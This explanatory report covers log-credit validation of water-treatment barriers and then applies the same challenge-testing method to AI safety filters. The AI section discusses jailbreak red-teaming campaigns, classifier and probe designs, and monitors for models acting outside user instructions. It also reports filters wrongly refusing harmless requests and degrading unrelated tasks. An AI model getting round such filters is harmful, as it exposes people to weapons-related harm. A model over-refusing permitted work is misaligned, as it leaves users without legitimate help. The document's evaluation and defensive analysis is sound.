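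MS2 suits membrane tests because it is only 24 nanometres across. It is less suitable for ultraviolet tests because it resists ultraviolet light far better than *Cryptosporidium* and *Giardia* do, so engineers have to correct the results before applying them to these parasites. Some human viruses, such as adenovirus, are even more resistant than MS2. According to the EPA, a reactor has to inactivate more than 6 logs of MS2 to demonstrate 3 or 4 logs of virus inactivation. Engineers can also test with two organisms, one more sensitive than the target and one less, and estimate the target's response from both. This removes the need for a correction, but there is no standard protocol, and testing organisations do it differently.

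### How the spike limits the result

The number of organisms in the feed puts a ceiling on the reduction that a test can show:

maximum log reduction = log₁₀(feed density / detection limit)

If the feed contains 10 million phages per millilitre and the detection limit is one per millilitre, a challenge test can show at most 7 logs of removal, even if the barrier lets nothing through. At 95% confidence, the limit is about 6.5 logs, because finding no phages in one millilitre is compatible with a true density of up to 3 per millilitre (the rule of three).

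Sewage usually contains too few organisms of its own for a challenge test. Pecson and colleagues found a median *Cryptosporidium* density of about 80 oocysts per litre in Californian sewage. If the laboratory's detection limit is one oocyst per litre, a test on that sewage could not show more than 1.9 logs of removal.

Engineers can increase the maximum removal a test can demonstrate by examining more of the treated water. Testing 100 millilitres instead of one lowers the detection limit to 0.01 organisms per millilitre and raises that maximum by 2 logs. They can also add more organisms, but live oocysts are expensive and scarce. Phages are cheap, but a laboratory has to dilute a very dense sample several times before counting them, and the EPA warns that this can introduce error.

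### The 95% rule

A barrier does not perform equally well in every test, so the engineer has to turn a spread of results into a single credit. In California, the credit may not exceed the log reduction that 95% of the challenge results achieved while the barrier was within its critical limits. Suppose that 20 tests of an invented barrier gave these log reductions:

3.6, 3.9, 4.0, 4.1, 4.1, 4.2, 4.2, 4.3, 4.3, 4.3, 4.4, 4.4, 4.4, 4.5, 4.5, 4.6, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 4.9

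Nineteen of the 20 results were at least 3.9, so the credit can be no higher than 3.9, even though the average is 4.3. With fewer than 20 results, the credit cannot exceed the lowest result, because each result then makes up more than 5% of the total.

The rule ignores how bad the worst results are. If the lowest result had been 1.0 instead of 3.6, the credit would still be 3.9. But a barrier that let through a tenth of the organisms one time in 20 would let through about 0.5% overall, a reduction of only 2.3 logs. An engineer who got such a result while every parameter was within its limits should suspect that the limits did not cover something important.

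Calculating the individual results can also be difficult. In a tank with mixing and recycling, incoming and outgoing samples taken on the same day are not from the same water, so they should not be paired. The USC ReWater Center's *Tapping into untapped potential* (2025) reports that shifting the sampling times by the average time water spends in the tank does not help. A cautious alternative is to fit one distribution to the incoming densities and another to the outgoing ones, draw from both at random many times, and take the 5th percentile of the differences. This can greatly reduce the credit. If both distributions have a standard deviation of half a log and their averages are 4 logs apart, the 5th percentile is only 2.8 logs. The center says the best method is still being researched and debated.

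### An ultraviolet reactor

Ultraviolet light leaves no residue in the water that a utility could measure afterwards. A sensor in the reactor can measure the light's intensity, but not the dose that each organism receives on its way through. Engineers therefore work out the dose from the share of test organisms that survive. NSF International's *Reduction of Microbial Contaminants in Drinking Water by Ultraviolet Technology* (2013) describes such a test on a small reactor with one lamp and one sensor. NSF, a non-profit testing organisation in Michigan, carried it out for the EPA's technology verification programme. The most demanding runs were at a flow of 175 gallons (about 660 litres) a minute, and one of them went as follows:

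1. In the laboratory, NSF exposed dishes of MS2 to known doses of ultraviolet and counted the survivors. For the water in this run, the results fitted the curve D = 14.9 × I + 1.88 × I², where I is the log reduction of MS2 and D is the dose in millijoules per square centimetre.
2. NSF injected MS2 into the water upstream of the reactor and took five pairs of samples, before and after treatment. In one pair the density fell from 78,700 phages per millilitre to 3,020, a reduction of 1.42 logs.
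3. The curve converts 1.42 logs into a dose of 24.9. The average for the five pairs was 27.7.
4. NSF divided this average by a validation factor of 2.28, which allows for bias and uncertainty. The result was a validated dose of 12.1.

The EPA requires an ultraviolet dose of 12 mJ/cm² for 3 logs of *Cryptosporidium* inactivation and 15 mJ/cm² for 3.5 logs. The weakest of the four runs at the same flow exceeded the 3-log requirement by about 1%. The reactor inactivated only 1.4 to 2.3 logs of MS2 in the four runs, but that was enough to support a 3-log credit for *Cryptosporidium*, which is much easier to inactivate with ultraviolet.

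The validation factor is a bias factor of 1.78 multiplied by an uncertainty allowance of 1.28. The bias arises because water takes many paths through the reactor, and some organisms pass quickly or far from the lamp. Organisms as sensitive as *Cryptosporidium* survive almost only on these low-dose paths, while MS2 also survives on paths with higher doses. MS2 survival therefore reflects something closer to the average dose and makes the reactor look more effective than it would be against the parasite. The uncertainty allowance comes from the spread among the five results in a run. NSF applied the largest spread found at that flow to all four runs.

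Imprecise measurements can therefore reduce the credit. The lowest dose that NSF measured was 56.7 at 50 gallons a minute and 48.1 at 100 gallons a minute, but the slower flow qualified for only 3.5 logs of *Cryptosporidium* while the faster one qualified for 4. One reason was that NSF used darker water at the slower flow, which increases the bias. The other was that the laboratory curve for those runs had an uncertainty of 33%, and NSF had to include any uncertainty above 30%. If NSF had been able to leave it out, the validated dose would have been about 25 instead of 21, enough to meet the 22 required for 4 logs.

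In some runs, NSF darkened the water with a chemical, and in others it left the water clear and dimmed the lamp until the sensor gave a similar reading. The sensor had to be reliable in both cases because its reading is one of the critical limits. For the 3-log result to apply, the sensor must show at least 105 watts per square metre at 175 gallons a minute, or at least 82 at 50 gallons a minute. The manufacturer had rated the reactor for 3 logs of *Cryptosporidium* at 260 gallons a minute, but the validation covers nothing above 175.

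A 3-log result for *Cryptosporidium* would not satisfy California's direct reuse rules. Those rules require utilities to design ultraviolet treatment for a dose of at least 300 mJ/cm², which is 25 times the EPA's dose for 3 logs of *Cryptosporidium*, and to validate it with a virus that resists ultraviolet.

### An ultrafiltration membrane

A membrane test is simpler because engineers can compare the counts before and after treatment without converting them into a dose. *Removal of Microbial Contaminants in Drinking Water* (NSF International, 2009) reports tests of a Siemens ultrafiltration membrane with a nominal pore size of 40 nanometres. NSF took five modules, the cartridges that hold the membrane fibres, from five production runs and challenged each with MS2, then spores of the bacterium *Bacillus atrophaeus*, then live *Cryptosporidium* oocysts. Each challenge lasted 30 minutes, with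 samples taken near the start, in the middle and at the end. NSF checked for leaks before and after each challenge by pressurising the module with air and measuring how fast the pressure fell.

| Organism | Density in the feed | Highest density after the membrane | Log reduction for the product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Cryptosporidium* | 320,000 to 750,000 per litre | none found | 5.5 to 5.7 |
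| *Bacillus* spores | 6 million to 11 million per 100 mL | 6 per 100 mL | 6.0 to 6.5 |
| MS2 | 9,700 to 78,000 per mL | 187 per mL | 1.9 to 2.1 |

The last column gives a range because the federal rule did not specify how to combine the samples from one module. NSF calculated the result in three ways, the strictest of which used the worst pair of samples. With any of these methods, if the test covers fewer than 20 modules, the product's result is that of its worst module.

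The membrane's measured log removal was higher for spores than for oocysts because NSF put more spores in the feed. No oocysts got through, so their 5.5 to 5.7 logs reflect only how many were in the feed. Some spores got through three of the five modules, so NSF considered spores a conservative surrogate for *Cryptosporidium*. Spores are also much easier to obtain in large numbers. The spore result is 6.5 logs because the federal rule caps membranes at that value, although two of NSF's three methods gave about 6.6.

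A regulator would probably grant less credit than the test showed, giving the usual 4 logs for the parasites and nothing for viruses. According to WaterRA, the credit usually depends on how small a loss of performance the plant's monitoring can detect. The pressure test can detect a leak large enough for an oocyst to pass through, but it cannot confirm that the membrane is still removing 2 logs of viruses.

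### Published tables, earlier studies and WaterVal

In California, a utility can validate a barrier with a study that the State Water Board has already approved, rather than running a new one. Eligible studies include those of membranes and ultraviolet reactors that followed the EPA's manuals. The utility must submit the original protocol and report, and the engineer for the reuse project must judge whether the treatment suits the new plant.

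A utility can also use the EPA's published inactivation tables. For chlorine, the utility multiplies the concentration by the contact time, so 2 milligrams per litre for 30 minutes gives 60. The table then gives the log credit for that value at the water's temperature and pH. The tables are based on earlier validation studies and apply only to the types of water and operating conditions they specify. Such tables are possible only where researchers understand the mechanism well enough to predict its effect and a plant can measure all the inputs continuously. The USC ReWater Center explains that filters made of sand or similar material do not qualify because no online instrument measures the inputs that the theory requires.

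Australia's WaterVal programme currently has five agreed protocols, each for a particular kind of treatment. Each protocol has nine elements, which closely match California's ten. The main difference is that California makes the size of the challenge a separate element. Both use the 5th percentile of the results. Brian Bernados, a former California regulator, told the USC ReWater Center that he and his colleagues had found the Australian protocols robust and "definitely borrowed from them."

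WaterVal's most distinctive idea is a choice of three tiers of evidence for membrane bioreactors, which combine biological treatment with a membrane. Branch, Salveson and colleagues (2023) describe them in *Evaluation of Tier 3 Validation Protocol for Membrane Bioreactors*:

| Tier | Evidence | Credit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Existing data from many plants | A low default that any plant within the operating envelope can claim |
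| 2 | Extensive testing of the particular product or plant | Usually higher, based on the 5th percentile of its results |
| 3 | A continuous measurement that tracks pathogen removal | Confirmed by the measurement, ideally in real time |

The Tier 1 credits in Australia are 1.5 logs for viruses, 2 for protozoa (which include both parasites) and 4 for bacteria. An American version gives 1 log for viruses and 2.5 for protozoa. A plant may do much better. *Validating Virus and Protozoa Removal and Surrogates* reports average reductions of more than 5 logs for *Giardia* and 3 each for *Cryptosporidium* and viruses in one full-scale bioreactor. A Tier 2 credit would be lower than these averages because it uses the 5th percentile. A site study covering all three pathogens can cost more than $500,000, so it makes financial sense only if the extra credit saves the utility from building another barrier.

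Tier 3 was still being developed in 2023. A membrane bioreactor stops pathogens in several ways at once. The membrane and the layer of dirt on it strain them out, sludge absorbs them, and other microbes eat them. Branch and colleagues explain that the importance of each mechanism depends on the pathogen, which makes it hard to find one measurement that tracks them all.

### How a validation can mislead

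An accurate test can still give a poor estimate of how a barrier will perform in use. In wastewater, organisms often stick together or to particles that shield them from chlorine and ultraviolet light. A laboratory suspension of single phages will then be easier to kill than the real hazard. A membrane, however, strains out clumps more easily than single phages, so a badly mixed feed makes it look better than it is. The 2013 recycled water guidelines from Victoria's Department of Health include an assessment of particles in the preparation for validating chemical and ultraviolet disinfection.

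Water may also flow differently in a small pilot reactor than in the full-scale one. If water can take a shortcut past the lamps in the full-scale reactor but not in the pilot, the pilot will overstate the dose. Some guidelines accept pilot results if the water velocities in both reactors match. The City of Lincoln avoided relying on this comparison by testing the full-scale reactor with MS2, according to *Bioassay Comparison of Similar Pilot- and Full-Scale UV Disinfection Systems*.

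Most tests also use new equipment. NSF ran the lamp for only 100 hours before its ultraviolet test, although the lamp's rated life is 4,000 hours. The runs with a dimmed lamp partly make up for this, but NSF did not test how well the reactor's cleaning system works over time. In another test, NSF challenged a Dow membrane both intact and with a cut fibre to see how damage affected the removal of MS2, according to AMTA, a membrane industry association.

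It can be hard to tell whether a membrane has deteriorated. NSF International investigated a water purifier for the US Navy in another report (2009), also titled *Removal of Microbial Contaminants in Drinking Water*. In a 2007 field test, the purifier's membranes had removed fewer *Bacillus* spores than the same type of membrane had in earlier laboratory tests. Either the membranes were leaking, or spores had collected on the clean side and were washing into the samples.

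NSF retested two of the used modules and found spores in the water it flushed through them before the challenge, even though the modules had been chemically cleaned. The laboratory was supposed to grow the samples on a medium that turns colonies of the test species orange, to distinguish them from spores left over from the field. Because of a miscommunication, it used a different medium and could not tell the two apart. The worse module's result of 2.4 logs was therefore unreliable. The counts fell during the test, as they would if old spores were washing out, but this did not rule out a leak.

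NSF also challenged the two modules with dead *Cryptosporidium* oocysts and reported an average removal of at least 4.3 logs over three pairs of samples. In one of the 12 pairs from the original test and a later repeat, the reduction was 3.2 logs. NSF had not designed the test to earn regulatory credit, but under California's 95% rule, 12 results like these would support a credit of no more than 3.2 logs.

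A validation can also stop applying when the plant changes. WaterRA lists changes that may require a new test, such as a different type of lamp or membrane, a new way of controlling the process, or new critical limits. California requires the engineer to identify the triggers for a new test in the original protocol, before anyone has a reason to argue that a particular change is too small to matter. If the plant doesn't change, one validation is usually enough in Victoria, though the state may require periodic retesting of some equipment, such as membranes that a plant relies on to remove viruses. Ordinary wear might not trigger a new test because it is not a design change, so utilities depend on daily monitoring to detect it.

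## Challenge-testing an AI safety filter

A developer can test a filter much as NSF tested the membrane. The developer feeds the filter a challenge set made up only of harmful exchanges and counts how many it lets through. Without a challenge set, if one output in 10,000 is harmful, the developer would have to search about 30 million ordinary outputs to collect 3,000 harmful ones.

### Preparing the test

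A miss rate is meaningful only after the developer has defined which outputs the filter must stop. Anthropic writes its definitions as a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives an example that allows recipes for mustard but forbids recipes for mustard gas. Harmful and harmless outputs are harder to separate in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that people who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against.

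The definition also needs to say how harmful a response must be to count, because a vague answer to a dangerous question may help nobody. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, had an unguarded model answer each test question and turned its answers into a list of key points. They counted a response as harmful if it scored at least half as many points as the unguarded model.

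The challenge set should represent the whole class. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI combines borderline and high-risk conversations from real traffic, cases from its own investigators, and synthetic examples of behaviour it has not yet seen in use for its current monitors. Experts in biology and cybersecurity check them. But real traffic contains only what people have already tried, and synthetic examples may resemble the synthetic data that trained the filter. Cunningham and colleagues guarded against such overlap by testing only on exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not used in training.

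The tester then has to isolate the filter from the model. If the model refuses a request, the filter has nothing to catch, and a test of the complete product would count the model's refusal as the filter's success. The simplest solution is to replay recorded harmful exchanges through the filter alone.

In November 2026, SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before release, with and without its filters. With full safeguards, every version refused the requests in a benchmark on evading screening. With the filters off, an early version rarely refused them (SecureBio, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused them all. The complete product had looked equally safe before and after the repair, although at first it relied on one barrier instead of two.

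### From misses to a credit

If a filter misses none of n representative harmful outputs, the rule of three puts its miss rate at no more than 3/n, with 95% confidence. The credit is the logarithm of the inverse:

credit = log₁₀(n/3)

Misses reduce the credit. With one miss, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and with five misses it becomes 10.5. These numbers are the upper 95% limits on the expected number of misses.

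| Harmful outputs tested | Credit with no misses | With one miss | With five misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 2.0 logs | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 3,000 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| 30,000 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| 3,000,000 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 5.5 |

Demonstrating each additional log of removal requires ten times as many harmful outputs. Cunningham and colleagues had about 7,000 recorded exchanges, so even a perfect score could not have supported more than 3.4 logs. Engineers testing water treatment can demonstrate more logs by adding more phages to the feed, because phages of the right strain are interchangeable, but someone testing an AI filter needs new text each time.

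An average over the whole set can also hide a weak spot. If the filter catches everything in English but only half in another language, the average depends on how much of each language the tester included. An assessor could instead calculate a credit for each group and award the lowest, as NSF does with membrane modules. This takes more data, because splitting 3,000 outputs into ten equal groups leaves 300 in each, enough for a credit of only 2 logs.

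The 7,000 exchanges provide one of the few published results for a filter component on its own. The best version of the group's probe had an attack success rate of about 1.4%, which would support a credit of about 1.8 logs if every exchange contained harmful output. If some contained only refusals or harmless text, the probe missed a larger share of the harmful outputs and the credit should be lower.

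### Duplicates and labelling errors

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, but people often build large test sets by rewording a small number of requests. Suppose that a developer writes 100 harmful requests and has a model produce 30 versions of each. If the filter recognises one version, it will probably recognise most of the others. Statisticians correct for this kind of clustering with an effective sample size:

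effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of versions of each request, and ρ is the correlation between the results for versions of the same request. The correlation is 0 if the results are independent and 1 if they are always the same.

| Correlation (ρ) | Effective n for 3,000 prompts | Credit with no misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3,000 | 3.0 logs |
| 0.1 | 769 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 194 | 1.8 |
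| 1 | 100 | 1.5 |

If a filter misses nothing, the tester cannot estimate ρ, because all the results are identical. The cautious choice is to count only the 100 original requests. This may be too strict, since Angell and colleagues found that rewording one request could change a model's probability of a harmful answer by more than five logs. A good test set would therefore include many different requests and many wordings of each.

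Labelling errors also affect the credit. If a fifth of the "harmful" outputs in a set of 3,000 are actually harmless, the effective n is 2,400 and the credit falls only from 3.0 to 2.9 logs. Harmless outputs that the filter correctly lets through will also look like misses, but a person can check those.

The worse grading error is to mistake a real miss for harmless text, because nobody will look at it again. If the grader recognises only a share s of the misses, the credit falls to log₁₀(n × s/3). Recognising half of them lowers the credit by 0.3 logs, and recognising one in 100 lowers it by 2. Filters and automated graders are often both language models, so the grader may well misclassify the same text that the filter does. In that case, s could be very low for the outputs that get through the filter.

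Anthropic checked its automated grader after a public test of its first-generation filters in February 2025. The grader had refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 0.26% of all submissions (about one in 385) would have had a different result on a rerun. A filter with 3 logs of credit may miss only one harmful output in 1,000, so a grader with that error rate could not establish the credit without people checking its work.

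### Why text has no most resistant organism

Water engineers can test a barrier against only its most resistant target because resistance is a stable physical property. For example, *Cryptosporidium* resists chlorine in every plant. An agreed "hardest text" would similarly save AI developers a great deal of work.

But how well a text resists a filter depends on what the filter has learned, which the developer can change by retraining. OpenAI used attacker models to write prompts designed to overcome its earlier models' refusals. On the high-risk biology prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% and GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3%. Half the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. Even if all of Astra's failures were on those prompts, it refused about 95% of that half. The prompts that were hardest for GPT-5.6 Sol to refuse were therefore a poor test of its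 successor. These figures are for model refusals, but a filter that learns from examples has the same problem.

An attack's resistance also depends on the kind of filter, just as a pathogen's resistance differs between chlorine and membranes. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier agreed less on how they ranked the same attacks than two separate classifiers did.

The text that is hardest to catch may also not be the most harmful, because disguising a request can make the model worse at answering it. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74% of the questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but only 49% under one type of attack and 32% under another. This wide range worried Cunningham and colleagues because attackers can probably find methods that preserve more of the model's accuracy.

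Old attacks can still show whether repaired weaknesses have returned, and OpenAI reruns known jailbreaks on new models for this purpose. Passing such a test supports a credit against those attacks and close variants. But testers have to search each new filter for the attacks it handles worst.

### Two generations of Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic calls its filters Constitutional Classifiers, after the constitutions that define what they should block. For the first generation, it used Claude to write prompts and answers in each allowed and forbidden class, translated and restyled them, and trained classifiers on the results. In a bug bounty, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours looking for a single strategy that would get a prototype to answer ten forbidden questions. Nobody succeeded, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

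A revised version of the filter increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and the computing required by 23.7%. Anthropic let the public attack it for a week, and it withstood the attacks for five days. By the end, 339 serious participants had spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four participants had obtained answers to all eight questions, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be universal.

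The successor, which Anthropic published in January 2026, runs its probe while the model writes. At each token (a word or part of a word), the probe computes a weighted sum of the model's internal activations and converts it into a score. The probe averages the scores of neighbouring tokens so that one odd word does not trigger it. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on a medium-sized open model would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

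When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a classifier that Anthropic built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. The final score is weighted 55% to the probe and 45% to the classifier. In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of this traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

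Anthropic gave red-teamers access to the guarded model and eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It offered up to $35,000 for a strategy that worked on all eight. An attack counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got harmful answers to more than five of the questions. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system, and the only high-risk vulnerability they found took 30 hours to find.

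The group had tested three other designs. The table gives computing costs relative to the group's own version of the first generation.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Relative computing cost | Share of real traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First generation | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
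| Two classifiers in a cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Production system (probe, then classifier) | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The cost saving is clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain. Cunningham and colleagues call the production system the most robust of the four because testers found the fewest vulnerabilities per attempt. But if it had been no better than the cascade of two classifiers, there would still have been an almost even chance of finding at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. Even at the first generation's rate, the chance would have been more than one in ten. The group also changed four of the eight questions and the bounty rules between campaigns.

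### Why 198,000 attempts do not earn 5 logs

One finding in 198,000 attempts looks like a reduction of 5.3 logs, or 4.6 with 95% confidence. Neither figure could serve as a credit.

High-risk vulnerabilities are much rarer than individual misses. For example, an attack that obtained five detailed answers about weapons would not count as a high-risk vulnerability, even though the filter would have missed five harmful outputs.

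The number of attempts is also much larger than the number of harmful outputs the filter could have caught, because testers experiment with harmless fragments and the model itself refuses many requests. Anthropic counted every query from any tester who had more than 5% of their queries refused by the classifiers. If the classifiers blocked just one of a tester's 19 queries, all 19 would count.

The attempts were also not independent. The testers averaged 114 an hour, so many must have been small variations on the one before. Suppose that the 198,000 attempts represented 300 distinct strategies, one of which worked. The upper limit on the success rate would then be 4.7/300, which supports a credit of 1.8 logs. The figure of 300 is invented, but any plausible number of strategies would give a result far below 5 logs.

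The choice of testers can change the outcome. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the cascade of two classifiers, but expert red-teamers outside the programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. In contrast, a membrane's result does not depend on the skill of the technician who adds the phages, provided the technician follows the protocol.

The campaign was useful because it found a weakness that Anthropic could repair. But a log credit requires a count of misses among a known number of harmful outputs.

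### Results from late 2026

OpenAI's current filters also work in two stages. A fast classifier identifies conversations about biology or cybersecurity, and a reasoning model then decides whether to block the response. Four outside red-teaming firms tested GPT-6 Astra together with its safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks, which the company then took steps to block. OpenAI's red-teamers often had an advantage over the outside firms because they could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies.

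In SecureBio's test of the same model, the safeguarded version refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Failing to refuse the other 17.1% corresponds to a reduction of less than 0.8 logs for the refusals and filters together. On OpenAI's set of severe biology requests, the model without any filters scored 0.998 for safety. If that score is the share of safe responses, it corresponds to a reduction of 2.7 logs.

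Adding filters cannot have made the model less safe by two logs. The two organisations used different requests and may have drawn the line between acceptable and harmful answers in different places. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it had also noted that the answers a model does give can vary greatly in risk. Until developers and assessors agree on the harmful class and the challenge set, a credit from one test will be little use for predicting the result of another.

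Anthropic's recent models come in pairs. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, as the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5.2 but with stronger safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Such pairs would be convenient for validation because an assessor could give both versions the same requests and attribute any difference to the safeguards. Anthropic reported in September that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of Fable 5.1. That is reassuring, but it cannot support a credit without the number and kind of trials.

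Fable's safeguards often divert a request to a less capable fallback model instead of blocking it. The software blogger paddo (2026) reports in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that every successful attack in Anthropic's own evaluations of the 5.1 models ran on the fallback model. An assessor should therefore count harmful answers from the fallback model as misses, even when the filter flagged the request.

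### The operating envelope and revalidation

NSF's validation of the ultraviolet reactor covered nothing above 175 gallons a minute. A filter's credit should have similar limits, which the developer would set out before the test:

- **Language and format.** Training on translated prompts may help a filter work in other languages, but only a test in each language can show that it does. The same applies to code, tables and images.
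- **Conversation length.** Cunningham and colleagues cut their 7,000 recorded exchanges to a maximum of 20,000 tokens, so the 1.4% result does not cover longer conversations.
- **Tools and interfaces.** OpenAI has a separate monitor for signs that Astra is acting outside its user's instructions. It does not apply this monitor to one of its programming interfaces, and for some requests through another, the monitor can raise an alert but cannot pause the conversation.
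- **Model version.** A probe reads the activations of one particular model. OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model because the patterns differ.
- **Software.** Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding infrastructure could let attacks through even when the classifier itself worked. The test should therefore include the system that will serve real users, much as Lincoln tested its full-scale reactor.

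A change to any of these should trigger a new validation, as should a new threshold, a retrained filter or a newly discovered type of attack. Current models would need revalidation often. In July 2026, Anthropic added a classifier to Claude Fable 5 to stop a jailbreak technique that had led to US export controls. The classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). This is at least 2 logs against that technique, but it doesn't measure protection against others. In August, Anthropic rewrote the constitution for Fable's biology classifier and retrained the classifier. New versions of the model followed in September and November.

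A membrane can keep its credit for years, but Fable's would have lapsed four times in about five months. Developers can replay a fixed challenge set automatically after every change, but they can't easily repeat 1,700 hours of human red-teaming that often. Cunningham and colleagues warn that relying on synthetic tests alone can produce filters that do well only on those tests. One solution would be to grant a provisional credit based on the automatic test and cap it at a lower level until people have attacked the new version.

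### The cost of wrongly blocked answers

A filter that blocks everything has no misses, so a credit means little unless it is reported with the share of harmless requests the filter blocks. Most filters produce a score and block anything that scores above a threshold the developer chooses. A lower threshold catches more harmful outputs but also blocks more harmless ones. Cunningham and colleagues set most of their thresholds so that the filters refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and then compared the filters' miss rates.

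When harmful exchanges are rare, even a filter with a low rate of wrongful blocks can stop more harmless exchanges than harmful ones. Suppose that one in 10,000 of 100 million exchanges is harmful, and that a filter with 2 logs of credit blocks 0.05% of the harmless ones. It stops 9,900 of the 10,000 harmful exchanges and about 50,000 harmless ones, so about five out of six blocked exchanges are harmless.

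Tightening the threshold to raise the credit can also make the filter refuse more benign requests. GPT-6 Astra let through about half as many of SecureBio's harmful requests as GPT-5.6 Sol did, a gain of 0.3 logs, but it refused 4.7% of the benign requests, compared with 1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both the model and its safeguards had changed, so the threshold alone may not explain the difference.

Anthropic accepted many more wrongful blocks when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It judged that the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model's accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell from 93% to 56% in tests affected by the safeguards. The August update cut biology-related diversions by about 85% by retraining the classifier to better distinguish harmless requests. Such retraining can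 reduce wrongful blocks without letting more harm through. Anthropic says the new classifier still "generally" responds to harmful and dual-use content, but a validation would have to measure how often it does.

Safeguards can also affect work unrelated to the hazard. paddo reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks, because cybersecurity filters interfered with tasks that had no cybersecurity content. In water treatment, by contrast, an excessive dose of ultraviolet light wastes electricity but doesn't prevent anyone from getting water.

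Developers can block less legitimate work by applying different limits to different users. Under its standard safeguards, GPT-6 Astra completes only 2.4% of tasks that require a working demonstration of a software flaw, which security teams need to decide what to repair first. It completes 92% for vetted organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme. The filter is then a different barrier for each group, so each setting would need its own challenge test and credit.

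## Monitoring the barriers through surrogates

A validation study measures what a barrier achieves during the test, but the plant may then run for years. Engineers can't repeat the challenge test every day because an MS2 count takes at least 24 hours, and producing enough of the phage for a full-scale plant is slow and expensive, as Seacord, Assouline and colleagues point out in *New Techniques, Tools, and Validation Protocols for Achieving Log Removal Credit* (2023). Operators instead monitor surrogates, which are easily measured quantities that track the barrier's performance. The barrier keeps its credit while its surrogates stay within the critical limits from the validation study.

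In California the utility has to prove this continuously. Under the California Code of Regulations, a process loses its credit if the online monitoring cannot show that it is within its limits, "regardless of the cause". A broken sensor therefore loses the utility as much log credit as a broken membrane. The Code of Federal Regulations (2007) was more lenient with small drinking-water plants. If a plant's continuous turbidity meter failed, staff could take samples by hand every four hours for up to 14 days before the plant was in violation.

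### Membranes

The main check on an ultrafiltration membrane is the pressure-decay test, the air test that NSF ran before and after each challenge. Operators have to take the unit out of service to run it. Surface tension holds water in the pores of an intact membrane, so compressed air escapes only by slowly diffusing through that water. If the membrane has a larger hole, the air pushes the water out of it and the pressure falls faster.

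*Additional filtration toolbox components*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), sets three criteria for such a test. Resolution is the size of the smallest hole that affects the result, and it must be 3 micrometres or less for *Cryptosporidium*. Sensitivity is the highest log reduction that the test can reliably verify, and it must be at least as high as the credit. The required frequency is once a day, unless the state approves less frequent testing.

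For a pressure test, the sensitivity is:

log₁₀(Q / (VCF × q))

Q is the flow of filtered water from the unit, and q is the flow through the smallest leak the test can reliably detect. VCF allows for particles building up on the dirty side of the membrane. Suppose a unit produces 1,000 litres a minute, the smallest detectable leak is 50 millilitres a minute, and particles are twice as concentrated at the membrane as in the incoming water. The sensitivity is then log₁₀(1,000 / (2 × 0.05)), or 4 logs. The credit is the lower of this figure and the challenge-test result, so a membrane that removed 6 logs in the challenge would receive only 4.

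Pressure tests cannot verify virus removal because smaller holes need higher pressure to clear them of water. Seacord and colleagues cite a range of 768 to 4,344 pounds per square inch (about 53 to 300 bar) for a hole of 0.01 micrometres. That pressure would damage any ordinary ultrafiltration membrane, so these membranes usually get no virus credit in the United States.

Between pressure tests, the plant measures turbidity, the cloudiness of the filtered water, at least every 15 minutes. If two consecutive readings exceed 0.15 nephelometric turbidity units (NTU), operators must run a pressure test immediately. If the unit fails that test, they must take it out of service and repair it. Turbidity can be measured continuously, but even laser instruments detect only particles larger than about one micrometre, ten times the size of the largest viruses.

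### Ultraviolet light and chlorine

For ultraviolet light and chlorine, the plant measures the dose instead of looking for leaks. eCFR's *Microbial toolbox options for meeting Cryptosporidium treatment requirements* requires plants to monitor the light's intensity, the flow and whether each lamp is working. The intensity reading falls if a lamp ages, dirt builds up on its sleeve or the water darkens. A higher flow gives organisms less time in the light, so the minimum sensor reading for NSF's reactor was higher at higher flows. Operators also have to check the sensor's calibration, because a sensor that reads too high would hide an inadequate dose.

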